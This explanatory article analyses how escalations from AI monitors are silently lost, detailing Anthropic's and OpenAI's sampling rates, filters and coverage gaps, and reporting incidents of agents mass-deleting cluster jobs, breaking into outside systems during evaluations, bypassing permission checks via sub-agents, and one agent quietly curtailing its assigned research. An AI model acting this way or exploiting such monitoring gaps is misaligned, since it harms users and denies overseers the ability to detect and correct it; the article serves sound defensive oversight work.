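# Detecting silent loss of escalations in AI oversight pipelines

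## How a flagged action is supposed to reach a person

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, rather than only answering questions. Companies now run more agents than their staff could watch directly, so they rely on monitors, which are automated checks, often AI models themselves, that read a record of what an agent did and mark parts of it for attention. Each mark is a flag. An escalation is a flag that the operator's rules require a person to see. An oversight pipeline is the chain of monitors, filters, queues, notifications and reviewers that carries an escalation to that person.

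An escalation can go missing anywhere along that chain. Often the failure shows up as an error message or a stalled task. In a silent loss, the escalation reaches no person in time, and the operator's dashboards look the same as if nothing had happened. To find such losses, an operator first has to know which parts of the system an escalation passes through and where one part hands it to the next.

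The most detailed public descriptions of this process come from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Both monitor the AI agents that their employees use for programming and research. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies them as the only developers known to have published anything about such monitoring. Both companies worry that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, could use its access to sabotage safety research or the training of later models.

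### From the log to a decision

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free up room on a shared computing cluster, and the agent deletes several hundred jobs that belong to other people.

A person can judge the action later only if a record of it exists. An agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request to run a command or open a file. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes again. The log stores each turn, and the turns of one session together form a transcript, or trajectory. Every later stage of the pipeline works from this log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, describes a case close to the example, in which an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster while working for an employee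 whose AI use the company did not log. Staff learned of it from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. Flags need to be logged too. On a platform for outside contractors, one setting switched off both a set of safety classifiers and the logging of their flags for eleven months.

If the session is in the log, software routes some or all of it to a monitor. Routing can fail too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which describes checks that outside evaluators could run at AI developers, gives the example of triage rules that mistakenly send high-risk activity to a weaker monitor. The monitor reads the transcript and returns a verdict, usually with a category and a severity. Here it flags the session because the agent deleted jobs nobody had asked it to touch.

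Monitors flag a lot of harmless work, so most pipelines add an automated second-stage filter that discards familiar false alarms and summarizes the remaining flags. This filter can also lose real ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two incidents in which the model Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither made it through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on a short list of catastrophic risks, and says it would have liked such cases to surface.

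Flags that survive the filter wait in a message queue, which is software that stores messages from one program until another is ready to take them. The queue is needed because the two programs run at different speeds and fail at different times. For example, a monitor may raise forty flags in a minute while the reviewers' case tool is restarting, and without a queue those flags would be lost. In a typical set-up, the sending program writes a message and the queue confirms that the message is stored. A receiving program then takes the message, and the queue hides it from other receivers for a while. The receiver opens a case in the reviewers' list and sends back an acknowledgement. The queue deletes the message only after it receives this acknowledgement. If none arrives within a set time, the queue makes the message available again.

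The sender's role ends when it receives the first confirmation. A monitor gets the same confirmation whether a reviewer reads the case ten minutes later or nobody ever empties the queue. If a receiver acknowledges a case before opening it and then crashes, the only copy can be lost. Many queues also delete messages once they reach a certain age. Small pipelines often use a database table, a ticket list or a chat channel instead of dedicated queue software, usually with fewer of these safeguards.

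Someone then has to learn that a case is waiting. A chat message or weekly list is enough for routine cases. For urgent ones, operators use a page, an alert that rings the phone of whoever is on duty. This stage can involve several steps. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, documentation for outside developers who build agents on its models, describes alerts sent by webhook, an automatic message from one company's server to another's. The message contains only an identification number. The developer's software has to verify the message, acknowledge it, and then fetch the alert with a key that has the right permission. If the key lacks access to the record, the fetch can return the same "not found" error as it would for a missing record, and by then OpenAI's server has already received the acknowledgement. The documentation warns developers not to treat alert delivery and retrieval as a complete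 audit history.

The reviewer comes last, and reads the transcript or a summary of it before deciding what to do. In the example, that could mean dismissing the flag, asking the engineer what happened, or calling in a team that can restore the jobs and restrict the agent. At Anthropic, staff report a confirmed problem on the internal Slack, a workplace chat service, and then consider how much effort an investigation deserves. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers had dismissed some monitor flags on training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. Those flags concerned training tasks, not the actions of deployed agents, but in either setting a wrong dismissal closes the case and adds one to any count of completed reviews.

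### Blocking approval and after-the-fact review

Whether anyone notices a lost flag depends a good deal on what the agent does in the meantime.

Under blocking approval, the agent stops before a risky step and waits for a person to decide. If the agent in the example had needed approval to delete jobs, a lost request would have left it stuck with the cluster still full, and the engineer would eventually have investigated. Under after-the-fact review, which both labs also call offline or asynchronous monitoring, the agent continues and a person reads the flagged record later. If that flag is lost, the agent still finishes on time, and the reviewers can't tell from their list that an item is missing.

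Blocking gives this protection only if an unanswered request counts as a refusal. Some operators set requests to be approved automatically after a few minutes without an answer, so that work does not stall. The system then approves a lost request as well. Engineers say that such a system fails open, whereas one that stops the agent fails closed.

Blocking each action until a person approves it slows the work. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, so developers tend to require human approval for only a few kinds of action and review the rest afterwards. OpenAI's documentation recommends roughly this, advising developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. It warns that an action may already be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. OpenAI's system can also halt the conversation for some types of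 request, but it only sends the alert for others.

After several security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier in its riskiest evaluations that monitors for attempts to break out of the test environment. Anthropic reports that when the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If that alert were lost, the attempt would still fail and the records would show that the task ended early, but someone would have to investigate why it ended to discover the attempt.

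### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic relies on after-the-fact review for most internal work. As of April 2026, it ran two monitors, both on Claude Opus 4.6. The completion-only monitor reads what the agent wrote in a turn, including its written reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads the instructions, earlier actions and results that the agent had available at that point. This monitor reads far more text per check, and Anthropic samples at a lower rate for it.

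| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion-only | All |
| Other turns with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
| Turns with action tool calls, from the most common agent scaffolds | Prompt-and-completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-completion | 0.2% |
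| All traffic, as an additional sample | Prompt-and-completion | 0.02% |
| Anything that the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt-and-completion | All |

The 25% rate covers more than a quarter of the work, because each sampled turn includes the earlier part of the session. Suppose the agent makes ten more tool calls after deleting the jobs, the full history stays in its prompt, and Anthropic samples each call independently. The chance that at least one sample contains the deletion is then 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. At the 0.2% rate, the chance is about 2%. The same conduct therefore gets very different scrutiny depending on whether the agent runs on a common scaffold or a home-made one.

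The newer version of the prompt-and-completion monitor flags about 1% of the ordinary internal traffic it reads, and a second stage removes 95% of those flags. Out of 100,000 monitored items, about 1,000 would be flagged and 50 would remain after the second stage. A summarising tool condenses what remains into around 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher. Across both monitors, Anthropic's researchers read roughly 50 trajectories a week.

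The second stage is the least tested. Anthropic checked it once, with five planted transcripts, four of which came through, and did not run this check on the filter behind the completion-only monitor. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, the share of real problems that a stage passes on to the next, so any recall figure for a filter can go out of date with the next update.

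The structure had changed little by the summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which covers events up to mid-July, gives the same sampling rates. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had taken over the prompt-and-completion monitor, which at some point read roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds, and people still reviewed about 50 trajectories a week. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the company would notice if its models began to misbehave badly. He cited the fact that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations and that Anthropic had found out only from a retrospective review prompted by an OpenAI disclosure. In a statement on August 31, Anthropic largely conceded the point about evaluations, saying that monitoring had missed them, especially third-party ones, and that it had generally run automated reviews only on a sample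 of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI does much less sampling. In March 2026 it described a monitor, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads the full conversation after a session ends, including reasoning and tool outputs. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. The traffic it didn't cover was mostly in bespoke or local set-ups. Over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents,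 reviewed the moderate alerts.

A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50 trajectories, although the two companies cover very different shares of their traffic. The similarity may be a coincidence, or the number may depend as much on how much a small team can read as on how much misconduct occurs. In the second case, an operator can learn little from a steady weekly count about what the filters are discarding.

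OpenAI cited as evidence of accuracy that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees separately reported. GovAI responds that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses on real traffic.

The coverage figure also applied only to internal coding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), monitoring had until then concentrated on internal coding, not on research workloads such as evaluations. The company is now extending monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

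According to the same report, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person paged can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a mechanism that would terminate an evaluation when nobody answers the page, so a lost page would stop the evaluation instead of going unnoticed.

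Until that mechanism works, an agent could run for an hour after the first sign of trouble before being paused, even if everyone met the targets. In the incident, agents uploaded a specially crafted file to Hugging Face at 04:35 on July 11 and within half an hour, by 05:04, had posted live credentials from its systems to a message board they shared. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, and the estimate doesn't cover whether the page would have reached someone who acted on it.

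### Why the stages multiply

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab's monitoring pipeline as three stages in series: an automated monitor, a filter that triages and summarises, and a small team that audits a minority of the surfaced cases. "In series" means that an item has to get through every stage. If delivery counts as a stage of its own, the probability that a bad action ends in a correct human judgement is

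P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(survives the filter, if flagged) × P(delivered, if it survives) × P(judged correctly, if delivered).

Suppose the monitor flags 92% of bad actions, 80% of those flags pass filtering, 99% of the remaining flags reach a reviewer, and reviewers judge 90% of those correctly. The pipeline then catches 0.92 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 66%, of bad actions. It misses about a third, even though three of the four stages have success rates of 90% or higher.

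The first two values correspond to results from Anthropic's tests. An early version of its prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 92% of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, and the 80% corresponds to four of the five planted transcripts. The other two values are only illustrative. With only five transcripts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from about 28% to over 99%, and that uncertainty alone would put the final result anywhere between 23% and 82%.

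How much the total rises depends on which stage improves. The later version of Anthropic's monitor flagged all of those synthetic transcripts, and raising the first rate from 92% to 100% lifts the total from 66% to 71%. Raising the filter's rate from 80% to 90% instead lifts it to 74%. Sampling adds another factor, so if the monitor receives only half of all bad actions, the total falls from 66% to 33%.

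The formula is exact only if each rate is measured on the items that reach that stage. Companies usually measure the stages on separate test sets, but a subtle case that barely triggers the monitor is probably also more likely to be discarded by the filter and dismissed by a tired reviewer. For such cases, the product of the separate averages is too optimistic. GovAI therefore asks companies to report what share of synthetic attack transcripts reaches human review, and what share of those the reviewers then escalate. It objects that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag such transcripts but not how often the transcripts get through the whole pipeline. The test with five transcripts partly measures this, for one filter on one day's traffic.

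Anthropic's partial answer to low catch rates per action is that a model that misbehaves at all will probably do so more than once, and catching one attempt is often enough. If each attempt has a 66% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 88% for two independent attempts and 96% for three. This works when the misses are random. But the second stage that missed the mass deletions did so twice, apparently for the same reason, and a filter that treats a whole class of events as unimportant will keep missing them however many occur.

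The assumption that misses are random is weakest for delivery. A 99% delivery rate over a year may mean that one escalation in a hundred is lost at random, or that delivery works perfectly for 361 days and fails completely on the other four. On those four days, the chance of a flagged action reaching a person is zero, however good the monitor is, and every repeated attempt is lost along with the first.

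## What counts as a silently lost escalation

A delivery channel failure counts as a silent loss only when it raises no error. Suppose the channel fails for four days. If the software raises an error on the first morning, staff repair the channel and read the stored flags late. Without an error, the four days look like any other quiet period, and nobody has a reason to go back for the flags.

An operator has silently lost an escalation when a monitor raised a flag, the operator's rules required a person to see it, no person received it in time, and nothing in the system reported the failure.

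Here, a reviewer has received a flag once they have the case open with enough of the record to judge it. A message in a chat channel that nobody reads does not count, nor does a case that someone closed in bulk with two hundred others. "In time" means by the deadline in the operator's rules. If the rules set none, a reasonable substitute is the last moment at which a decision could still change the outcome. For deleted files, that might be the day the backups expire.

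A failure counts as reported only if a signal reached somebody responsible for the pipeline. An error line in a log file that nobody opens doesn't count. Neither does the damage itself, so if staff discover a lost flag because jobs have vanished from a cluster, the loss was silent until then.

### Failures that resemble it

Several other failures can also leave a dangerous action unchecked. Each breaks at least one of the four conditions.

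| Failure | Monitor raised a flag | Rules required a person to see it | A person received it in time | Something reported the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent loss | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Missed detection | No, though a monitor looked | – | – | – |
| Coverage gap | No, because no monitor looked | – | – | – |
| Discard under the rules | Yes | No | No | – |
| Flag read and dismissed | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
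| Backlog | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the list of waiting cases |
| Visible outage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, an error or alarm |

Silent losses, missed detections and coverage gaps all leave reviewers with a shorter list of cases than they should have, so reviewers cannot tell a silent loss from the other two. The operator can identify a silent loss by counting flags at both ends of the pipeline, because the monitor will have raised more flags than the reviewers received. The two counts agree after a missed detection or a coverage gap, even though a dangerous action went unseen.

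Second-stage filters exist to discard flags, so a discarded flag is a lost escalation only if some rule entitled a person to see it. That rule must be separate from the filter, because if an operator defines escalations as the flags the filter passes, no discarded flag can count as a lost escalation.

A backlog is a queue of flagged cases that grows faster than staff can clear it. Reviewers miss deadlines, but anyone who opens the queue can see why. A backlog becomes silent loss if the queue deletes cases past a certain age. The effect is similar if the dashboard shows how many cases staff closed this week but not how long the oldest open case has waited, because managers see steady output while an urgent case goes unreviewed.

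If a reviewer reads a flag and wrongly dismisses it, a second reviewer can reopen the case because there is a record of the reviewer's name, the time and the decision, but a silently lost flag has no such record.

The labels matter because different kinds of loss need largely different repairs. Improving the monitor won't stop a queue from deleting flags, and sessions that nobody logged will still be missed even if the queue becomes more reliable.

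### Two ways to miss deleted jobs

Anthropic's incidents with deleted cluster jobs show how similar damage can come from different failures.

In the two mass deletions by Claude Mythos Preview, the monitor raised a flag each time, but the second-stage filter kept it from the researchers. No component reported a fault, because the filter was probably following its instructions. Anthropic later established that the monitor had flagged both incidents, which suggests that the flags were still on record and that staff had learned of the deletions some other way.

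It is less clear that any rule required a person to see these flags. Anthropic calls the deletions a clear violation of what the user intended. Its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lists severe violations of user intent first among the things the monitors look for, but the filter's instructions set narrower priorities. The flags were silently lost if the monitors' list is the rule, but if the filter's instructions are the rule, the filter carried out a policy that Anthropic later regretted.

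The monitors' list seems the better guide because it sets out the conduct Anthropic wants to know about. The filter is meant mainly to remove false alarms, and neither deletion was one. But the list dates from August, four months after Anthropic disclosed the deletions, and the rules may have been looser before. With that reservation, these two incidents are closer to a documented silent loss than anything else the company has described.

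Silent losses of escalations may not be isolated. Mowshowitz points out that the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it lost most of the true positives. He worries that such losses follow a predictable pattern, or that an agent could trick the filter.

The case of the agent that deleted jobs while working for an unlogged employee is an example of a coverage gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. No monitor covered the sub-agents, and one of them deleted the jobs.

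Testing the delivery channel would not have revealed this, because Anthropic could have traced every flag from that month to a reviewer and still known nothing about the sub-agents. Anthropic would need to change what the filter keeps for the flagged deletions, and add logs and monitoring for the unlogged agent, which had neither. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. Its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

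### Eleven months on the contractor platforms

The contractor platforms are harder to classify. Through vendors, Anthropic pays outside workers to talk to its models and judge the answers, and uses their feedback in training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out people seeking biological weapons.

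Classifiers on other traffic block answers that would help someone build such a weapon. The contractor traffic carried a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags.

Whether this was a silent loss depends on whether the classifiers produced flags that the software then discarded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on this traffic. The same article quotes Anthropic's report as saying that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since a classifier that does not run flags nothing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* resolves the conflict by saying that traffic the classifiers would have flagged was not recorded and so did not reach review.

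On that reading, no flag ever existed, and the case is a coverage gap. Anthropic's phrase alone would also fit a classifier that ran but whose verdicts the software immediately dropped, which would be a silent loss at the very start of the pipeline. The company would have found it hard to tell the two apart, because neither leaves a count of flags to compare with the reviewers' count. In both cases, the useful comparison is one step earlier, between the 133 million exchanges and the number for which a classifier left any result, which was zero.

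Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to draw dangerous answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations with potential dual use, meaning information that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

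The 62 offer some reassurance. The red-teaming transcripts offer less, because a real attempt would have been hardest to tell apart from ordinary work there. Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If one of the 378 transcripts had been a genuine attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including it. Anthropic's other argument doesn't depend on the sample. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes that meaningful help with a weapon would take sustained exchanges over weeks.

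Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not considered the contractor platforms in its February risk report, which it published while the gap was open. It has since raised the risk it assigns to that period from very low to low.

### Flags that people read

Reviewers at Anthropic received the flags on flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. They dismissed some as false positives, so this was an error of judgement rather than a silent loss.

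There was also something like a backlog. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and defects were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month to address the pace, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and put them back only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag to address the wrong dismissals. Neither measure would have helped if flags had been lost on the way to the reviewers, and perfect delivery would still have sent the same flags to the same overloaded people.

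The most serious harm in these cases followed a flag that people had read and discussed. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. The flag concerned a user's conversations rather than an agent's actions, but it passed from an automated check to human reviewers in the same way.

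OpenAI confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the account went to human review, where staff considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not refer it. AP (2026) reported that the company's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Fortune (2026) reported that about a dozen employees took part in the debate.

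Accounts differ on who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that survivors' lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, of overruling investigators who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. On both accounts, people received the flag months in advance and made a decision about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for the failure to alert the police, and Global News reports that the company has committed to strengthening its referral criteria. Changing the criteria is the right kind of fix when people have read a flag and decided not to act on it.

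After the ban, the suspect opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about this account until after the shooting, and nothing public indicates that a monitor flagged it. On present evidence, this part of the case is a missed detection rather than a silently lost escalation. If a flag from the second account turned up in an unread queue, the classification would change.

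### Why silence proves little

Operators rarely state the reasoning "no alerts arrived, so nothing went wrong", but they rely on it whenever they take an empty list for a good week. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold:

1. A monitor examined everything the agents did.
2. The monitor flagged every action that deserved it.
3. The filter kept every flag that a person should see.
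4. The channel delivered every flag that the filter kept.
5. Somebody would have noticed an alert that arrived.

Coverage has failed on the contractor platforms, with the unlogged agent, and in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar lists the dates Anthropic gave for the evaluations. The earliest break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, so the absence of alerts during that time was not evidence that no break-ins had occurred. Anthropic began its retrospective review only on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

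Detection fails when a monitor measures the wrong thing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looks harmless but makes models misbehave. One agent had misgivings and decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish old ones. It wrote this decision in plain language in the notebook, which the researchers could open at any time, and other agents followed. The automated scores went on as normal, and no monitor flagged the entry. Three days later someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

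The two mass deletions are evidence against the premise about filtering. None of the incidents above clearly involves a delivery failure, but that doesn't show that AI companies' channels work well. Anthropic found most of its failures through damage, an outside disclosure or a chance look at a file. If a flag about an action that did no visible damage were lost between the filter and the reviewer, nobody would have a reason to look for it.

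The last premise concerns people. A page sent at night reaches someone only if the phone is on and its owner still works there, and a weekly list needs a reader who would notice if it stopped coming.

### What a silent week is worth

Silence is still evidence of a kind, and its strength depends on how many flags the operator had reason to expect.

Suppose an operator puts the chance that the channel is broken at 1%. A broken channel delivers nothing, so it is certain to produce a silent week. A working channel produces one only by luck. If flags arrive independently of each other, at an average of λ a week, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of receiving none as e^(−λ). Bayes' rule then gives

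P(broken | silent week) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−λ)).

With three expected flags, e^(−3) is about 0.05, and the result is 0.01 ÷ 0.059, or 17%. With 0.1 expected flags, or roughly one every ten weeks, e^(−0.1) is about 0.90, and the result is 1.1%.

| Flags expected in the week | Chance of silence if the channel works | Chance that the channel is broken, after a silent week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1% |
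| 1 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.6% |

A 17% chance that the channel is broken justifies a ten-minute check. If nobody checks and the next week is also silent, the chance rises to 80%, and after a third silent week to 99%. The channel that carries one flag every ten weeks reaches 17% only after thirty silent weeks. The estimates for these longer silences assume that a broken channel was already broken when the silence began.

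Operators set their highest severity level so that it almost never triggers. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding, for example, put no real conversation at that level in five months. A lack of alerts at that level therefore doesn't show whether the channel is working or disconnected.

The operator usually cares more about the agents than about the channel, and can use the same method to assess them. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each week that an agent does something that calls for escalation, and that a working pipeline would alert someone two times in three. On the channel with 0.1 ordinary flags a week, silence lowers the 2% to about 0.7%. Nearly all of that reduction depends on the operator's starting belief that the channel works, which the silence has barely tested. With three expected flags, silence lowers the chance to 0.9%. With ten, the chance stays at 2%, because the channel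 is almost certainly broken and silence on a broken channel is not evidence about the agents.

Anthropic's researchers would notice at once if their roughly 50 trajectories a week fell to zero. But suppose that one source, say the monitor on a less common scaffold, normally contributes three of the 50, and its connection breaks. The expected total drops to 47. Random variation alone moves a count of that size by about seven in either direction, so a week with 47 cases raises the chance that the connection has broken from 1% to only 1.1%. If the operator counts each source separately, the broken one shows zero instead of the expected three, and the chance is again 17%, which is high enough to be worth acting on.

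The Poisson formula also assumes that flags arrive one at a time. In practice, a single bad session can set off twenty flags, followed by weeks with none. Silent weeks are then more common on a working channel than e^(−λ) implies, so the table makes them look more alarming than they are. An operator with a few months of records can instead replace e^(−λ) with the share of weeks that were silent while the channel was known to work.

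Comparing flag counts with those of past weeks requires a period when the channel worked. The contractor platforms never had one, since the classifiers were off from the day Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and a record of past weeks would have shown only zeros. The later review gives some idea of how many flags there should have been. Excluding Anthropic's own teams, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 440 transcripts over about 48 weeks, or about nine a week. The original classifiers might have been less sensitive, but even if they had caught only a third as many, the platforms would have produced about three flags a week, and two weeks without any would have made a broken channel the more likely explanation. The silence lasted eleven months because nobody had worked out how many flags to expect.

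## Receipts: sent, delivered, read and acted on

A receipt is a message back to the sender confirming that an escalation has reached a stated stage, such as delivery or a decision. If the receipt doesn't arrive by a set time, the sender can raise an alarm about that escalation. Receipts can therefore reveal a problem with a single escalation, whereas comparing flag counts with past weeks reveals a broken channel only after enough flags have failed to arrive. A receipt's usefulness depends on which stage it confirms.

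### Five stages

Suppose a monitor flags the agent that deleted other people's cluster jobs, and the pipeline pages a reviewer. The sending software could get up to five different confirmations.

| Stage | Typical receipt | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A queue or mail server reports that it has stored the message | The message expires there, or the next server refuses it |
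| Delivered | The reviewer's phone or inbox reports that the alert has arrived | The phone is on silent, or its owner has left the company |
| Opened | The case tool records that someone opened the case | The reviewer closes it again after two seconds |
| Understood | The reviewer states what the agent did | The reviewer assumes that a colleague will handle it |
| Decided | The reviewer records a decision | The decision is wrong, or nobody carries it out |

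The first three receipts are common because software can produce them without the reviewer's effort, while the last two require a person to do something. Medical researchers use a similar scale for test results. The review *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes how difficult it is to ensure that results are sent, received, acknowledged and acted upon.

A receipt for a late stage does not always mean that the earlier stages happened. For example, a reviewer who closes cases in bulk records a decision on each without opening any of them.

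### Rejected emails and unread ones

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code, accidentally deleted about 300 GB from the main database. Colleagues looked for the daily backups and found the storage empty, because the backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping with an error. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the system did send emails about such errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the authentication it expected. The backup job had no other way to report a fault, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab recovered most of its data only because an engineer had made a copy six hours earlier for an unrelated test. It still lost around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

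These warnings failed at the first stage. A mail server that refuses a message normally reports the refusal to the sending server, so evidence of the failure probably existed within seconds of each email. Nobody had arranged for a person to see it. A holding place for undeliverable messages can close this gap.

Knight Capital's warnings got further, reaching staff before the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician at the trading firm failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which left old code called Power Peg in place. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, 2012, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the affected order router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". When the market opened at 9:30, the old code began sending orders without checking how many shares it had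 already traded. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

Delivery receipts would have shown nothing wrong, since all 97 of Knight's emails went out to the group. A rule requiring someone to open each email within 15 minutes would have raised an alarm at 8:16, more than an hour before the losses began. But Knight would probably not have applied that rule, because it had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not review them. They were never escalations under Knight's own rules, and receipts don't help when the operator has classed a warning as routine. GitLab's rejected emails closely match a silent loss, because GitLab wanted people to see its backup errors.

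Knight's staff also had trouble interpreting information they did look at. At the market open, senior employees saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up in one account. The screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, so viewers had to know it already. The account also mixed positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where each had come from. An "opened" receipt would have correctly recorded that staff had viewed the screen, but it would have been little help.

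An alert can also go to someone who has left the organization. At Pleroma, an open-source social networking project, a maintainer needed a backup and found that the latest one dated from February 2022. The backup emails were set to go to an engineer who had left. The maintainer could not tell whether those emails had been reporting errors or had stopped.

### The end-to-end argument

A more reliable email system would have helped GitLab but not Knight. Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) gives a general reason why improving the channel can't be enough.

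Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk, a network carries it, and computer B writes it to another disk. The disk may return wrong data, the software may garble the file in memory, the network may drop part of it, and either computer may crash halfway. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The copy can fail at any of these points, and most of them lie outside the network.
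2. The network can check only its own part of the work. It has no way to tell whether B wrote the file to disk correctly.
3. Even with a perfect network, the programs at the two ends therefore have to check the result. Program B reads the finished copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original.
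4. This final check also catches the network's mistakes, because a file garbled on the way fails the comparison and A sends it again.
5. So the network's own checks can reduce the number of repeats, but they cannot guarantee a correct copy.

Saltzer and colleagues support the second step with an incident at M.I.T., where a network verified data on each hop between gateway computers. Programmers assumed that this made the whole route reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps happened while the gateway copied data inside its own memory, where no check applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

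The same reasoning applies to receipts. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a confirmation whenever it delivered a message, but this was of little use to applications. The sender needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and much could go wrong between delivery and action. Only the receiving application could report that, by replying, in the paper's words, "I did it" or "I didn't".

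The purpose of an oversight pipeline is to get a person's judgement on an action the monitor has flagged. The queue, the notification service and the phone can each confirm their own hand-off. Even with all three confirmations, the operator doesn't know whether anyone has judged the case, and a better queue would not change that.

The end-to-end argument depends on choosing the right ends, which Saltzer and colleagues warn can take careful analysis. An operator who treats the reviewer's phone as the far end will find a delivery receipt sufficient. A better endpoint is the reviewer's decision or, if the decision calls for action, the completion of that action, such as a colleague restoring the jobs. GitLab moved its backup checks in this direction. An email reporting a successful backup would not have shown whether anyone could restore data from the file. GitLab now runs automated daily tests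 that restore its databases from backup.

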